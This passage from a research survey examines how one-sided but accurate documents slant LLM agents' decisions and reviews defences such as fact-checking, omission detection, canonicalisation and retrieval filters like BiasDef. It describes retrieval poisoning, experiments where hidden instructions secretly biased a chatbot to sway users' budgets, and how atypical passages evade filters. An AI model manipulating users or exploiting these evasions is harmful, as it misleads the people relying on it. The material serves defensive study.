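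In one case, posts about a siege at a Sydney café mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people. Three of the five runs concluded that there were 13 hostages, and the judge agreed, although the posts didn't establish that everyone counted was a hostage. The judge sometimes went against the majority, as when it rejected the rumour about the Ottawa gunman's religion that four of five runs had accepted. But neither the votes nor the reports added any evidence about the events, so agreement among the runs didn't corroborate their conclusions.

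A monitor that flagged only hesitant answers would also have missed many of these errors. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the model reported confidence of 80% or more and then accepted the rumour in at least half the runs.

### Summaries and sources that agree

Another kind of monitor compares an answer with its sources. Under the standard Zheng and colleagues describe, a summary is consistent with its source if everything it says is in the source, reported accurately and without contradiction. "The supplier's valves passed in March, May and June" meets this standard as a summary of the supplier's page. A summary that added the two failures from general knowledge might not meet it.

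A monitor can also compare the sources with one another. Five pages about five successful batches don't contradict each other, and a page about a failed April batch wouldn't contradict them either, even though it would support a different decision.

Wu and Saxena's results suggest that looking for contradictions adds little. They tested SMART, a retrieval method that considers relevance, similarity between passages and contradictions. When they added five one-sided passages, SMART cut these passages' share of the top five places from 92–93% to 21%. MMR, a simpler method that only avoids passages similar to those already chosen, cut it to 22–23%. With SMART, answers still moved by 80–105% of their usual lean, compared with 125–203% without a filter. Even without an attack, both methods reduced relevant pages' share of the top places from 64% to about 35%.

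### A comparison that can expose slant

A consistency test can reveal slant if it changes the presentation between answers. Suppose a valve's true reliability is 80%, and an agent estimates 90% from the supplier's page and 70% from a competitor's equally one-sided page. Repeating the question with the same page would give similar estimates, but comparing the estimates from the two pages reveals a 20-point gap.

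Rewording is easy to test this way, because a program can turn "eight passed" into "two failed" using only the original page. Selection is harder to test, because someone has to find documents that support the other side. If the competitor's page also praises the supplier, the gap may disappear even though the bias is still there.

A gap also doesn't show which answer is right. If the competitor published a weak argument against a strong one, the midpoint between the answers would be a poor estimate.

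### Checking the source as well as the claim

Schlichtkrull argues for a wider form of fact-checking in a position paper published at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2025. It is meant to catch "attacks by content", meaning misleading information that filters for hidden commands miss. Schlichtkrull proposes that agents choose which claims are worth checking, search for outside evidence, assess the source, decide what to believe and explain the decision to the user.

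To test the idea, Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 invented cases involving charities, finance, health, law, politics and useless products. In each case, a model had to decide whether to include a misleading document in a summary for a user. Some versions added a sentence refuting the document, a critical background check on its source, or both.

| What the model received | Average share of documents passed on | Range across models |
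|---|---|---|
| Document alone | 88% | 62–98% |
| With a refutation | 39% | 3–77% |
| With a source warning | 15% | 0–50% |
| With both | 5% | 0–32% |

The models received ready-made refutations and warnings, so the experiment shows that they can use a correction but doesn't test whether an agent can find one. Schlichtkrull notes that the best fact-checking systems reached the right verdict on only 60–65% of real-world claims in a 2024 evaluation. All the test documents were also attacks, so a model that rejected everything with a warning attached would have scored perfectly. Such a model would be useless if a competitor could attach warnings to honest pages.

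For true but slanted text, the proposal helps mainly by searching for evidence and assessing sources. "The March batch passed" is true, so a fact-checker can't honestly refute it. But a search for independent tests might find the failures, and a note that the supplier chose the results would give the agent a reason to discount them. In the earlier example of five favourable reports, assessing the sources could lower the agent's confidence from 97% to 81%, but only the missing reports could lower it to 50%. An agent that searches for evidence but keeps only the labels "supported" and "refuted" would discard those reports.

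### Checkers that look for omissions

Some newer systems look for what a text leaves out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OmiGraph, which collects news on the same subject from the three days before an article appeared. A language model compares the article's sentences with those in the other reports and describes what the article omits and why. OmiGraph then combines these descriptions with the output of an ordinary misinformation detector.

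OmiGraph improved all nine detectors it was tested with. Adding it to one based on BERT, a small language model, raised the F1 score from 71.1 to 75.3 on English posts and from 78.5 to 84.1 on Chinese ones. But the task was to separate misinformation from real news, so these scores don't measure how well OmiGraph finds slant in true reports.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from finding real omissions. When a language model invented the missing context instead of taking it from other news, the English score still reached 74.2, which kept about three-quarters of the improvement. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) proposes stating the missing fact instead of only describing the type or purpose of the omission. That would at least give a person something specific to check.

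OMGuard first describes the impression that a news preview (the headline and picture) gives, then the impression that the full article gives, and judges whether the difference is misleading. Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 previews, half of them misleading.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Misleading previews caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training for the task | 68% | 42% |
| OMGuard, the same model after training | 86% | 88% |
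| Qwen3-VL-235B, without training for the task | 86% | 76% |

These scores probably overstate performance on ordinary news. Li and colleagues kept only cases that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 labeled the same way, which removed the ambiguous ones. Three human annotators agreed with more than 94% of the labels, so errors shared by the two models are a smaller concern than the missing ambiguous cases. OMGuard also treats the full article as the standard. It could catch a misleading headline above the valve supplier's complete test results, but not a page that leaves those results out.

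### Misleading conclusions

The impression a text leaves may matter more than any single omission. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026) classifies messages by comparing the conclusion a reader is likely to draw with the one the evidence supports. One example gives accurate poverty figures for the Trump and Biden presidencies. It encourages readers to credit or blame the presidents' policies but says too little about the pandemic and temporary relief programmes.

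Yi's dataset contains 2,216 public messages that professional fact-checkers had examined. Among the 2,052 messages where a way of misleading was identified, the most common were unsupported inference (24.8%), exaggeration (22.8%) and omission or selective presentation (17.6%). Only about 16% involved fabrication or alteration. These shares describe the messages that fact-checkers examined, not public debate as a whole.

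Five recent models then had to classify the messages, given the claim and a short description of its context but not the evidence. They were good at stating what a reader would conclude, matching the reference fully in 84–97% of cases. They were much worse at identifying how the message misled. For omission, F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.09 for Gemma 4 12B to 0.46 for Claude Fable 5. For messages that weren't misleading, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.39.

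The low scores for omission are unsurprising, because the models didn't have the evidence that would reveal what was missing. The result for harmless messages is harder to interpret. The dataset contained only 63 of them, so labeling even a few of every hundred misleading messages as harmless would lower the score sharply. A purchasing agent would mostly read ordinary pages, so a checker that often suspects harmless text could block many good orders.

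### Which omissions matter?

Every text, including an honest report, leaves out almost everything. Wang and colleagues sorted the omissions in 1,000 articles and found that misinformation more often left out comparisons and other people's viewpoints, while real news more often simplified complex issues. These tendencies can help a detector, but they don't show whether a particular omission is misleading.

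Sometimes the text contains a clue that something was left out. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) discusses a German newspaper report that half of those surveyed considered a public broadcaster's programmes balanced and 22% thought they leaned left, which leaves 28% unexplained. A reader who sees batch tests listed for March, May and June might ask about April. But the supplier may not have tested a batch that month, and it could have avoided the question by leaving out the dates.

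Without such clues, a checker needs other sources and a way to rank what they contain. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) defines the problem as a subtraction:

omissions = important statements about the event − statements in the article.

"Important" is hard to define. If the checker ranks statements by how many outlets report them, it will treat a fact that most of the press ignores as unimportant. The formula also covers only missing statements, and the study leaves excessive emphasis to future work, so an article that mentions everything important but buries half of it would pass.

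For an agent, importance can depend on the decision. An omitted fact x matters if adding it to the documents S would change what the agent should do:

D(S) ≠ D(S + x).

This extends Metropolitansky and Larson's test of missing context from the verdict on a claim to the decision. Whether a fact matters then depends on the buyer, since two failures in ten might rule out a valve for a boiler but not for a garden hose. In practice, a developer would have to use the agent's actual decisions in place of the right ones, so if the agent overreacts to alarming facts, the test would count too many of them as important. The test also needs candidate facts to add, and the supplier may be the only one who has the two failed results.

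## Does the slant reach the people who rely on the model?

A slanted page that passes every check does no harm until someone acts on it. The purchasing agent in the valve example places orders itself, but many companies would have it write a recommendation for a human buyer. In that case, the supplier's page does harm only if it slants the recommendation and the slanted recommendation changes what the buyer does.

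If one-sided documents tilt 60% of recommendations, and a tilted recommendation changes 20% of decisions, about 12% of decisions change. But researchers have mostly measured the two steps in separate experiments, and multiplying their results is risky because the slant documents produce may be weaker or stronger than the slant experimenters show to people. Models also add slant of their own when they summarise ordinary text.

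### Summaries with a different tone

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and each summary positive, neutral or negative. On average across the models, the summary's label differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases.

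An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reported that four models changed the label in 21.86% of cases. The final version added Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-4B. If the results for the first four stayed the same, the two added models must have changed the label in about 36% of cases.

The earlier version also breaks the changes down by direction. Adding up its figures gives the share of all summaries that sounded more or less favourable than their source:

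| Model | Reviews: more favourable | Reviews: less favourable | News: more favourable | News: less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

For reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Three of the models made reviews more favourable about as often as less favourable, and Phi-3-mini mostly toned down praise. Overall, the first four models did not give summaries a positive framing, contrary to *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, a press release from the researchers' university, UC San Diego. The two added models may lean that way.

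Some of the changes may be labelling errors. If GPT-4o-mini mislabelled 5% of texts at random, the labels would differ in nearly 10% of source-summary pairs even if every summary kept the tone of its source. About three-quarters of summaries kept the label, but a low rate of change doesn't protect the buyer, because a faithful summary of a supplier's flattering page is also flattering.

The models' summaries also sometimes favoured the start of a text. Alessa and colleagues split each source into thirds and compared the embedding of each third with that of the summary. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was closer to the first third than to the middle by more than a set margin. A supplier that puts its passes first could benefit. But openings often state the main point, so a good summary may resemble them anyway.

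### Framing that human writers leave out

A summary can keep a neutral tone and still push one interpretation. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared 27 systems' summaries of BBC articles with one-sentence human summaries of the same articles. One human summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat in South African burgers and sausages. One system's summary of the same article said that the country had "been hit by a growing scandal".

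A jury of three OpenAI models labelled 15,499 summaries as framed or not framed. An expert in linguistics labelled 320 of the systems' summaries to check the jury, consulting a second expert when unsure. The expert agreed that 77.8% of the summaries the jury called framed were framed, but also found framing in 16.3% of those the jury had cleared. If the jury calls a share f of a system's summaries framed, the corrected rate is

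rate = 0.778f + 0.163(1 − f).

By this measure, people framed 31% of their summaries on health and science and about 53% of those on politics. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often exceeded these rates, and nearly all of them did so on politics. Small models often fell below the human rate, though Pastorino and Moosavi attribute this partly to their summaries being too poor to express a clear frame.

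The correction is a weak point in the comparison with people because it is based only on model-written summaries, and the jury may make different mistakes on human writing. The correction also applies the same two percentages to every system. Where framing is rare, a larger share of the jury's "framed" labels will be false alarms, so fixed percentages overstate framing there and understate it where framing is common. The true differences between systems may be larger than the corrected ones.

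Within a family of models, larger versions framed slightly less often, but size alone doesn't explain the results. Further training on the BBC summaries was associated with a drop in framing of 8 to 19 percentage points, which suggests that framing depends heavily on the writing a model has learned to imitate. The systems tested are old, and GPT-4 was among the most advanced.

The people and the systems summarised the same articles, so a system with a higher rate either added frames or kept more of the articles' own. The higher rate doesn't show that readers were misled or that the frames favoured a particular side.

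### From a summary to a purchase

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether a change of tone affects people. In their study, 70 participants read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or model-written summaries of those reviews. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases, compared with 52.3% for those who read the originals. The paper's abstract describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is about 31 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 60%.

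The researchers chose summaries that changed the framing in an extreme way, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version, only 1.4% to 2.2% of review summaries made that change. If the full effect occurred in 2% of summaries and nowhere else, purchases across all reviews would rise by only about 0.6 points. The full effect matters more for a seller who can reliably produce such summaries, but the experiment did not test whether sellers can do this.

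ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes one example from the study. A reviewer first praised a Samsung tablet, then complained about its storage, connection and battery, and finally decided to return it. The summary mentioned the storage problem but presented the faults as minor compared with the tablet's strengths. Someone who read only the summary would not learn that the reviewer had decided to return the tablet, which was the strongest evidence in the review.

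The summaries differed from the full reviews in length and style as well as tone. To isolate the effect of tone, a third group would have to read summaries that kept the original sentiment. The sample of 70 people is also small. If they were split evenly and each judged one product, the margin of error on the gap between the groups would be about 20 points either way. Several answers per person would narrow it somewhat.

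The participants also only said what they would buy and didn't spend their own money. ScienceBlog reports that positively reframed summaries raised the price people were willing to pay by 4.5%, or about $6 on a $130 pair of headphones, which is a smaller effect than the gap in stated purchases suggests.

### Accurate articles with a different emphasis

An experiment by Amir Tohidi, Samar Haider and Duncan Watts comes closer to isolating emphasis than the reviews experiment, which did not hold the information fixed. They used language models to write equally accurate articles that stressed different aspects of an issue. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before collecting data, and found that the differences in emphasis significantly shifted readers' attitudes to policies and their emotional responses. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*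 (Qiu and Mei, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that advertisers could influence people without naming a product.

This is the most direct evidence that model-written slant can affect people without any falsehood. But a significant result can still be small, and in ordinary political framing, effects on attitudes have rarely carried over to behaviour. The articles also had the slant the researchers wanted, while a model that summarises a one-sided set of documents might produce a weaker slant.

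*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with a much larger sample, 4,829 people in total. Messages that language models wrote to persuade changed people's attitudes to policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. The results don't show what a seemingly neutral summary would do.

A slanted article may also make readers wary. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, had models rewrite political news in a neutral or extreme tone and with balanced or one-sided framing. They then asked 180 Americans, 45 for each combination, about the articles. Readers felt more negative emotions when the tone was extreme, and they trusted the articles less. An extreme tone also made balanced articles seem more biased, perhaps because readers reacted to the heightened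 language of the side they opposed.

The effect of one-sidedness is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, it is more nuanced than the effect of tone, while according to the introduction, tone changed little and framing mattered more for perceived bias. With 45 people per version, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more between two versions. Some rewrites also dropped quotations that the researchers meant to keep. If readers distrust an extreme tone more than a one-sided selection, a calm but selective summary would mislead them more effectively, but this experiment is too small to show whether they do.

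### Budget advice from a biased model

People often discuss a decision with a model instead of reading a single text. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans each played a mayor dividing a budget between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a division, discussed it with GPT-3.5-turbo and submitted a final version. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral.

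The largest shifts occurred when the model opposed the participant's party. The table shows the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points.

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

These figures compare people's answers before and after the conversation. Compared with the neutral model, the conservative one clearly changed Democrats' spending on education and veterans, but its effects on welfare and public safety could be due to chance. The liberal model clearly changed Republicans' spending only on education and public safety.

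Fisher and colleagues then used GPT-4 to classify how each model had argued. They found no significant difference in persuasion techniques, such as repetition or appeals to authority, but the framing did differ. For example, the conservative model's arguments focused more on security, the neutral model's focused less on it, and the liberal model's focused more on fairness and equality. People checked 5% of GPT-4's labels and found them at least 95% accurate.

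This suggests that emphasis helped to move the budgets, but it doesn't show that emphasis caused the shifts. The difference in persuasion techniques narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), so the techniques may have differed too. The researchers also didn't test the same advice with only the framing changed. In 48% of the budget conversations, participants asked for the model's opinion, so some may simply have followed an explicit recommendation. Since a budget has no correct answer, the experiment shows that the model influenced participants, but not that it led them into mistakes.

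About 54% of the participants who talked to a biased model recognised the bias. It influenced them about as much as those who didn't recognise it, although the study may have been too small to detect a moderate difference. People who said they knew more than most about AI were influenced somewhat less on a few measures. Fisher and colleagues did not randomly assign that knowledge, so the difference may come from something else, such as education or confidence.

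In a second task, participants learned about obscure political topics from the model. On the topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral version moved members of both parties in a liberal direction. So unless the facts themselves favoured the liberal position, some of the slant in the model's answers did not come from the researchers' instructions.

Participants exchanged an average of about five messages with the model, and the researchers measured their views immediately afterwards. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the effect fades within a day or grows over months of use. It also biased the model through hidden instructions, which a company that runs a chatbot can write but an outside supplier can't. The same applies to the advertising research that Qiu and Mei cite, in which a persuasive model nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored products.

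### From the sources to the decision

*The Illusion of Choice*, presented at ICML in 2026, traces the effect of the documents through to the final decision. It tested people and AI agents that relied on a RAG system to make hypothetical decisions with known right answers. Manipulating the system lowered accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and 28 for agents acting on someone's behalf.

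These losses don't measure the effect of slant alone, because the researchers both planted material in the sources and used the system's instructions to make the model reframe what it retrieved. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 30% with both. The documents alone might have lowered it to 75% or to 35%. A supplier controls only the documents, so the danger a supplier poses depends on how much they lower accuracy by themselves. Poisoned sources may also contain false statements, which would go beyond slant.

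The study also tested whether people and agents would correct their first decision after seeing new evidence. Agents did so 93% of the time and people 40%, which is encouraging for systems that can find the missing evidence. But agents were worse at recognising manipulation, and wrongly reported it 48% of the time, compared with 30% for people.

Only 60% of people who had used a manipulated system recognised the manipulation, even after the researchers had disclosed it. At the study's rates, if 10 of every 100 systems were manipulated, people would correctly suspect 6 of those 10 and wrongly suspect 27 of the other 90, so only 18% of their suspicions would be right.

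The researchers could separate the effects by using only true documents and varying the documents and the instructions independently. One group would use a system with balanced documents and ordinary instructions, and another would use the same system with one-sided documents. The difference in their accuracy would show how much harm a supplier could do by choosing which true documents to include. A third group could read the one-sided documents directly, and comparing it with the second group would show whether the model weakens or strengthens the slant.

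## Can slant be removed before the model reads the text?

A developer or marketplace can put software between a slanted page and the agent to reword the text, remove parts of it or fetch other documents. The simplest case is a single probability, because the software can state both the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't.

### Stating both sides of a number

Canonicalisation means rewriting every input into one standard form before the model decides. Zhang and colleagues applied it to their benchmark of requests for advice, which includes the question about investing in a friend's startup.

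| Version | What the prompt gives |
|---|---|
| Gain wording | A 60% chance of a good outcome |
| Loss wording | A 40% chance of not getting one |
| Standard form of both | A 60% chance of a good outcome and a 40% chance of not getting one |

For comparison, they left the wording unchanged and instructed the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them, not on whether the prompt sounded positive or negative. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered 32 situations at four probabilities, three times per version.

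| Remedy | Answers that differed between gain and loss wording | Extra risk seen under loss wording (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| Instruction to ignore the wording | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Standard form | 6.7% | −0.01 |

The standard form turns the gain and loss prompts into the same text, so the models had no difference left to react to. If C is the rewriting step, then

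C(F, p1) = C(F, p2),

and the decision can differ only by chance. The remaining 6.7% is close to the 7.1% of answers that differed when the researchers simply repeated a prompt. The instruction probably helped less because the model still read the original wording.

The method makes answers consistent by design, so their consistency is little evidence that they improved. Zhang and colleagues note that stable advice can be bad. The standard form always puts the chance of success first. If that order makes a model's advice more optimistic, every user gets the same optimistic advice, and comparing the two versions can't reveal it. Researchers could check by putting the chance of failure first in half the runs.

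The benchmark's prompts have a fixed slot for the probability, which makes the substitution easy. On a supplier's page, the software would have to find the claim and work out the number it leaves out. It could turn "two of the ten batches failed" into "eight passed and two failed", but it couldn't complete "eight batches passed" unless the page gave the total. The standard form also removes any clue in the writer's choice of words, which is a loss only if the writer was neutral.

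### Taking the praise out of listings

Praise such as "world-class" has no counterpart for the software to add, so the software has to remove it or set it apart. Wang tested both approaches on tools with numerical limits. As before, the praised tool's limit was too low for the user's request, and the plainly described tool could do the job. Wang gave the models the listings either as prose or as separate fields, such as "Function" and "Capability limit". The table shows how often the models chose the capable tool.

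| Listing format | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with praise | 49% | 89% |
| Fields, with praise in a field of its own | 75% | 87% |
| Fields without praise | 88% | 100% |

Deleting the praise, without adding fields, brought nano to 84% correct choices and accounts for 35 of the 39 points it gained. The fields mattered mainly when the praise stayed in, and even then they made no clear difference for mini. Wang made this comparison after seeing the data, but it suggests that a marketplace should hide sales text from agents before reformatting the listings.

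Fields also did not prevent every mistake. Nano's correct choices rose from 43% to 100% in web search, where all the numbers were counts of results, but only from 28% to 70% in the file task, which mixes megabytes and gigabytes. Wang suggests stating limits in the units that users' requests use.

Compulsory fields could also help reduce selective omission. A supplier's page can leave out two failed batches without the buyer knowing, but an empty field for "batches failed" shows the buyer that something is missing. If the supplier enters zero instead, a fact-checker might catch the lie. This works only if someone verifies the fields, which Wang didn't test.

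Removing praise also removes the reason to write it. Suppose two equally good tools compete, and praise multiplies the odds of an agent picking a tool by κ. If both providers use praise, each gets half the traffic, and one that stops gets 1/(κ + 1). The most a provider should pay for praise, as a share of the value of its half, is

(κ − 1) / (κ + 1).

Wang estimated κ at about 23 for nano and 10 for mini, so a seller could reasonably spend up to 92% or 82% of that value on praise. If the marketplace hides sales text and shuffles the listings, κ is 1 and praise gains the seller nothing.

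### Labels, warnings and sanitisers

A marketplace that doesn't want to delete its sellers' text can add a notice instead. In exploratory experiments, Wang had five models choose between two tools that did the same job, one of which had sales language in its listing. Wang either labeled that listing "Sponsored" or warned the model in its standing instructions that some tools were commercial partners. The table shows how often each model picked the tool with sales language.

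| Model | No notice | "Sponsored" label | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 65% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 85% | 58% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 34% | 51% |

The label reduced the preference in four of the five models, and the warning reduced it in one. An unbiased model would pick each of two equally good tools about half the time. The warning brought Claude close to that rate, but the label overcorrected, making Claude avoid a tool that was just as good. The experiment covered only three types of tool, and the effects could be much larger or smaller for others. A "Sponsored" label also marks only payment, so a supplier that writes its own flattering page and pays nobody wouldn't get one.

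*LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* reports that standard defences against prompt injection and other adversarial attacks were largely ineffective against the slanted comparison articles in FramingBench. These articles contain none of the hidden commands or strange text that such defences often look for. The paper proposes two more effective alternatives: sanitising the document before the model ranks the products, and having users state their criteria. A stated budget made shopping agents' choices steadier in the MIT Media Lab's tests, and stated criteria should help for the same reason, because they give the model something other than the article's emphasis to decide by.

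A sanitiser needs to tell persuasion from information. *SCI-Defense* (2026) has GPT-4o-mini score the text added to a product description from 0 to 1 on five kinds of persuasion, including appeals to authority and to popularity. A plainly stated certificate, such as "ISO 9001 certified", should score at most 0.2 for authority, while text that cites many laboratories, experts and official recommendations should score at least 0.7. GPT-4o-mini is also instructed not to penalise ordinary factual statements.

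This catches slant that a fact-checker would pass, because a text can score highly even if every endorsement in it is real. But a page that reports the March, May and June results in neutral language would score close to zero. The judge is also a language model reading text that someone wrote to persuade language models, so its scores need testing against the same techniques.

### Rewriting biased sentences

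Wikipedia asks its editors to write from a neutral point of view, and their corrections provide examples of how to neutralise a sentence. Pryzant and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, collected 180,000 biased sentences together with the neutral versions that editors wrote. They distinguish three kinds of bias:

- Framing bias is loaded wording, such as "pilfered from" instead of "based on".
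- Epistemological bias is phrasing that subtly makes a statement seem more or less believable.
- Demographic bias is an assumption about a group, for example that all programmers are men.

*A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023) describes a method in which a detector finds the biased words and an editor rewrites them. *Multimodal Political Bias Identification and Neutralization* (2025) proposes a variation for news, in which a model hides the biased words and predicts neutral replacements from the rest of the text and the article's pictures.

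*AutoJourn* (2026), a system for machine-written news, rewrites sentences using models trained on the Wikipedia sentences. The rewriting lowered a bias detector's estimate of the probability that a sentence was biased by 82–85%. The rewrites also closely matched neutral reference versions, scoring about 0.96 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, with 1 being a perfect match.

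Neither figure is good evidence that the rewrites are faithful. If an editor changes one word in a 25-word sentence, the biased original already scores 0.96 against the corrected version. The detector measures how biased the language sounds, so replacing "pilfered from" with "based on" would improve the score even if something had been stolen and the neutral version was misleading. A rewrite might also change a report that a valve "burst and could have killed the operator" to say it "did not meet pressure requirements", which would lead a purchasing agent to underestimate the danger.

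Rewriting a text in calm wording can also hide a warning sign. In the fake-news experiments, neutral rewriting led Llama to accept nearly half of the false celebrity stories it had previously caught. A purchasing agent might similarly lose a reason to distrust a supplier whose original page was full of extravagant claims.

Larger language models tend to rewrite too much. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) compared GPT-4's neutral versions of Wikipedia sentences with those of human editors. GPT-4 usually removed the words that the editors had removed, but it also made many other changes, despite instructions to make as few as possible. Crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's versions for fluency and neutrality, but they may have been responding to better grammar and style, which don't help a purchasing agent. Each unnecessary change could also alter a fact. Language models in the study were poor at recognising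 which edits broke Wikipedia's neutrality policy, so a system can't safely rely on them to leave neutral sentences alone.

*UnBias-Plus* (2026) addresses this by marking each biased phrase, rating its severity, explaining the problem and suggesting a replacement, alongside a full neutral rewrite. Its developers tested it on 175 biased and 175 unbiased news samples, and counted needless edits and invented content as well as missed bias. They offer several versions because a model that finds more biased phrases isn't necessarily the best at leaving unbiased text alone. An agent that reads only the final rewrite can't reject bad suggestions the way a human editor can.

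A more general method filters text for relevance instead of looking for bias. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023), Weston and Sukhbaatar have the model rewrite everything it has received, keeping only what is relevant to the question, and then answer from the rewritten version alone. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), this did better than answering directly on three tasks that contained opinions or irrelevant material: factual questions, mathematical word problems and longer pieces of writing. It suits text where the distraction is easy to separate, such as a user's guess at the answer. But the model that slant might sway also selects what is relevant. If a supplier's page presents two failures as a minor footnote, the rewriting step could drop them, and the final answer would not take them into account.

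### Making room for other documents

No rewriting of the supplier's pages can add a report that they leave out. If the report exists elsewhere, the retrieval software can make room for it by not filling every place with similar documents. MMR, which Wu and Saxena tested against one-sided passages, chooses documents one at a time. After the first, it picks the document d with the highest value of

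λ × similarity(d, question) − (1 − λ) × similarity(d, closest document already chosen).

Wu and Saxena set λ to 0.5, which gives relevance and novelty equal weight. In the salt-water example, the supplier's page matches the buyer's question at 0.90 and ranks first. A reworded copy matches the question at 0.89 and the first page at 0.98, so it scores −0.045. An independent survey matches the question less closely, at 0.75, but it also matches the first page less closely, at 0.60, so it scores 0.075 and ranks second.

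The formula limits copies but doesn't stop the first page, which is selected on relevance alone. This fits the earlier finding that when five passages were added, they took about one place in five under MMR and SMART. Both methods also exclude useful documents, because good answers to the same question resemble each other. BRRA, a third method, searches with randomly altered versions of the question. It barely helped, and answers still moved by 122–202% of their usual lean.

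### How BiasDef finds a one-sided group

Wu and Saxena's own filter, BiasDef, looks for a group of passages that are both unusually relevant and unusually one-sided. It works in five steps.

1. It fetches more passages than the model will read.
2. It gives each passage a relevance score and a polarisation score, using the fetched passages themselves to find the main direction of disagreement.
3. It tries different relevance thresholds. Each one divides the passages into a more relevant group and a less relevant group, and BiasDef picks a threshold at which their polarisation scores differ most.
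4. It makes two corrections. It clears passages in the more relevant group whose polarisation scores resemble the other group's, as long as this makes the groups more distinct. Then it adds less relevant passages whose embeddings lie close to the suspicious group.
5. It removes the suspicious passages and gives the model the most relevant of the rest.

The measure of difference in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. BiasDef sorts the polarisation scores into bins. If P(i) is the share of the more relevant group in bin i, and Q(i) is the share of the other group, the divergence is

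KL = Σ P(i) × ln[P(i) / Q(i)].

Suppose the software fetches ten pages about a valve. The supplier wrote the four most relevant pages, and all four are favourable. The other six are ordinary pages, of which two are favourable, two neutral and two unfavourable. The most relevant of these six is unfavourable, and the next most relevant is neutral.

| Pages above the threshold | Divergence |
|---|---|
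| 2 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.06 |

The divergence peaks at four pages, where the supplier's pages end. Wu and Saxena prove that such a peak occurs whenever every added passage is more relevant and further to one side than all the ordinary ones. Real added and ordinary passages overlap, so BiasDef needs the corrections. To find passages that the threshold missed, it uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a passage is from the centre of the suspicious group relative to the group's spread in each direction.

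The table compares the methods on the Wikipedia questions. Except in the last column, the attacker added five passages, and ranges cover the two opposing sides. The shift is how far DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's answers moved from their usual lean.

| Method | Places held by added passages | Shift in answers | Places held by relevant pages | Same, without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 92–93% | 125–203% | 6–7% | 64% |
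| MMR | 22–23% | 87–118% | 26–27% | 34% |
| SMART | 21% | 80–105% | 26–27% | 35% |
| BiasDef | 19% | 12–28% | 48% | 56% |

BiasDef kept far more of the relevant pages than MMR or SMART did, and answers shifted much less. With GPT-4.1 and ten added passages, it cut the shift from 122–201% to 13–21%. On average, it reduced the shift by a factor of 8.8 on the Wikipedia questions, but only 2.7 on the questions from Reddit discussions. It took about half a second per question and didn't require changes to the model.

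Even when nobody was attacking, the filter reduced the share of places held by relevant pages from 64% to 56%, a relative drop of about 12%. Almost any set of documents can be split at some threshold where the two groups differ most, so the filter can flag a group of honest pages as suspicious.

BiasDef's failures were also concentrated in fewer than 30% of questions. For the rest, it kept every added passage out of the top five. If that rate holds when five passages are added, those passages must have taken more than three of the top five places, on average, in the questions where BiasDef failed, to reach 19% overall. MMR had a similar average, but it may reflect about one added passage for most questions. A buyer who occasionally gets an almost entirely one-sided set of passages may be worse off than one who always gets a single slanted passage.

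About a quarter of the added passages were atypical, meaning less relevant or less one-sided than Wu and Saxena intended. When the attacker added five passages, 60–67% of the atypical ones evaded the filter, compared with 19–20% of the typical ones. A lone passage is also hard to catch because it doesn't form a group, and 86–93% of atypical passages got through when the attacker added only one. An attacker who knows about BiasDef could write atypical passages on purpose. Each would probably do less harm because it would rank lower or be less slanted, but Wu and Saxena haven't tested this kind of attack.

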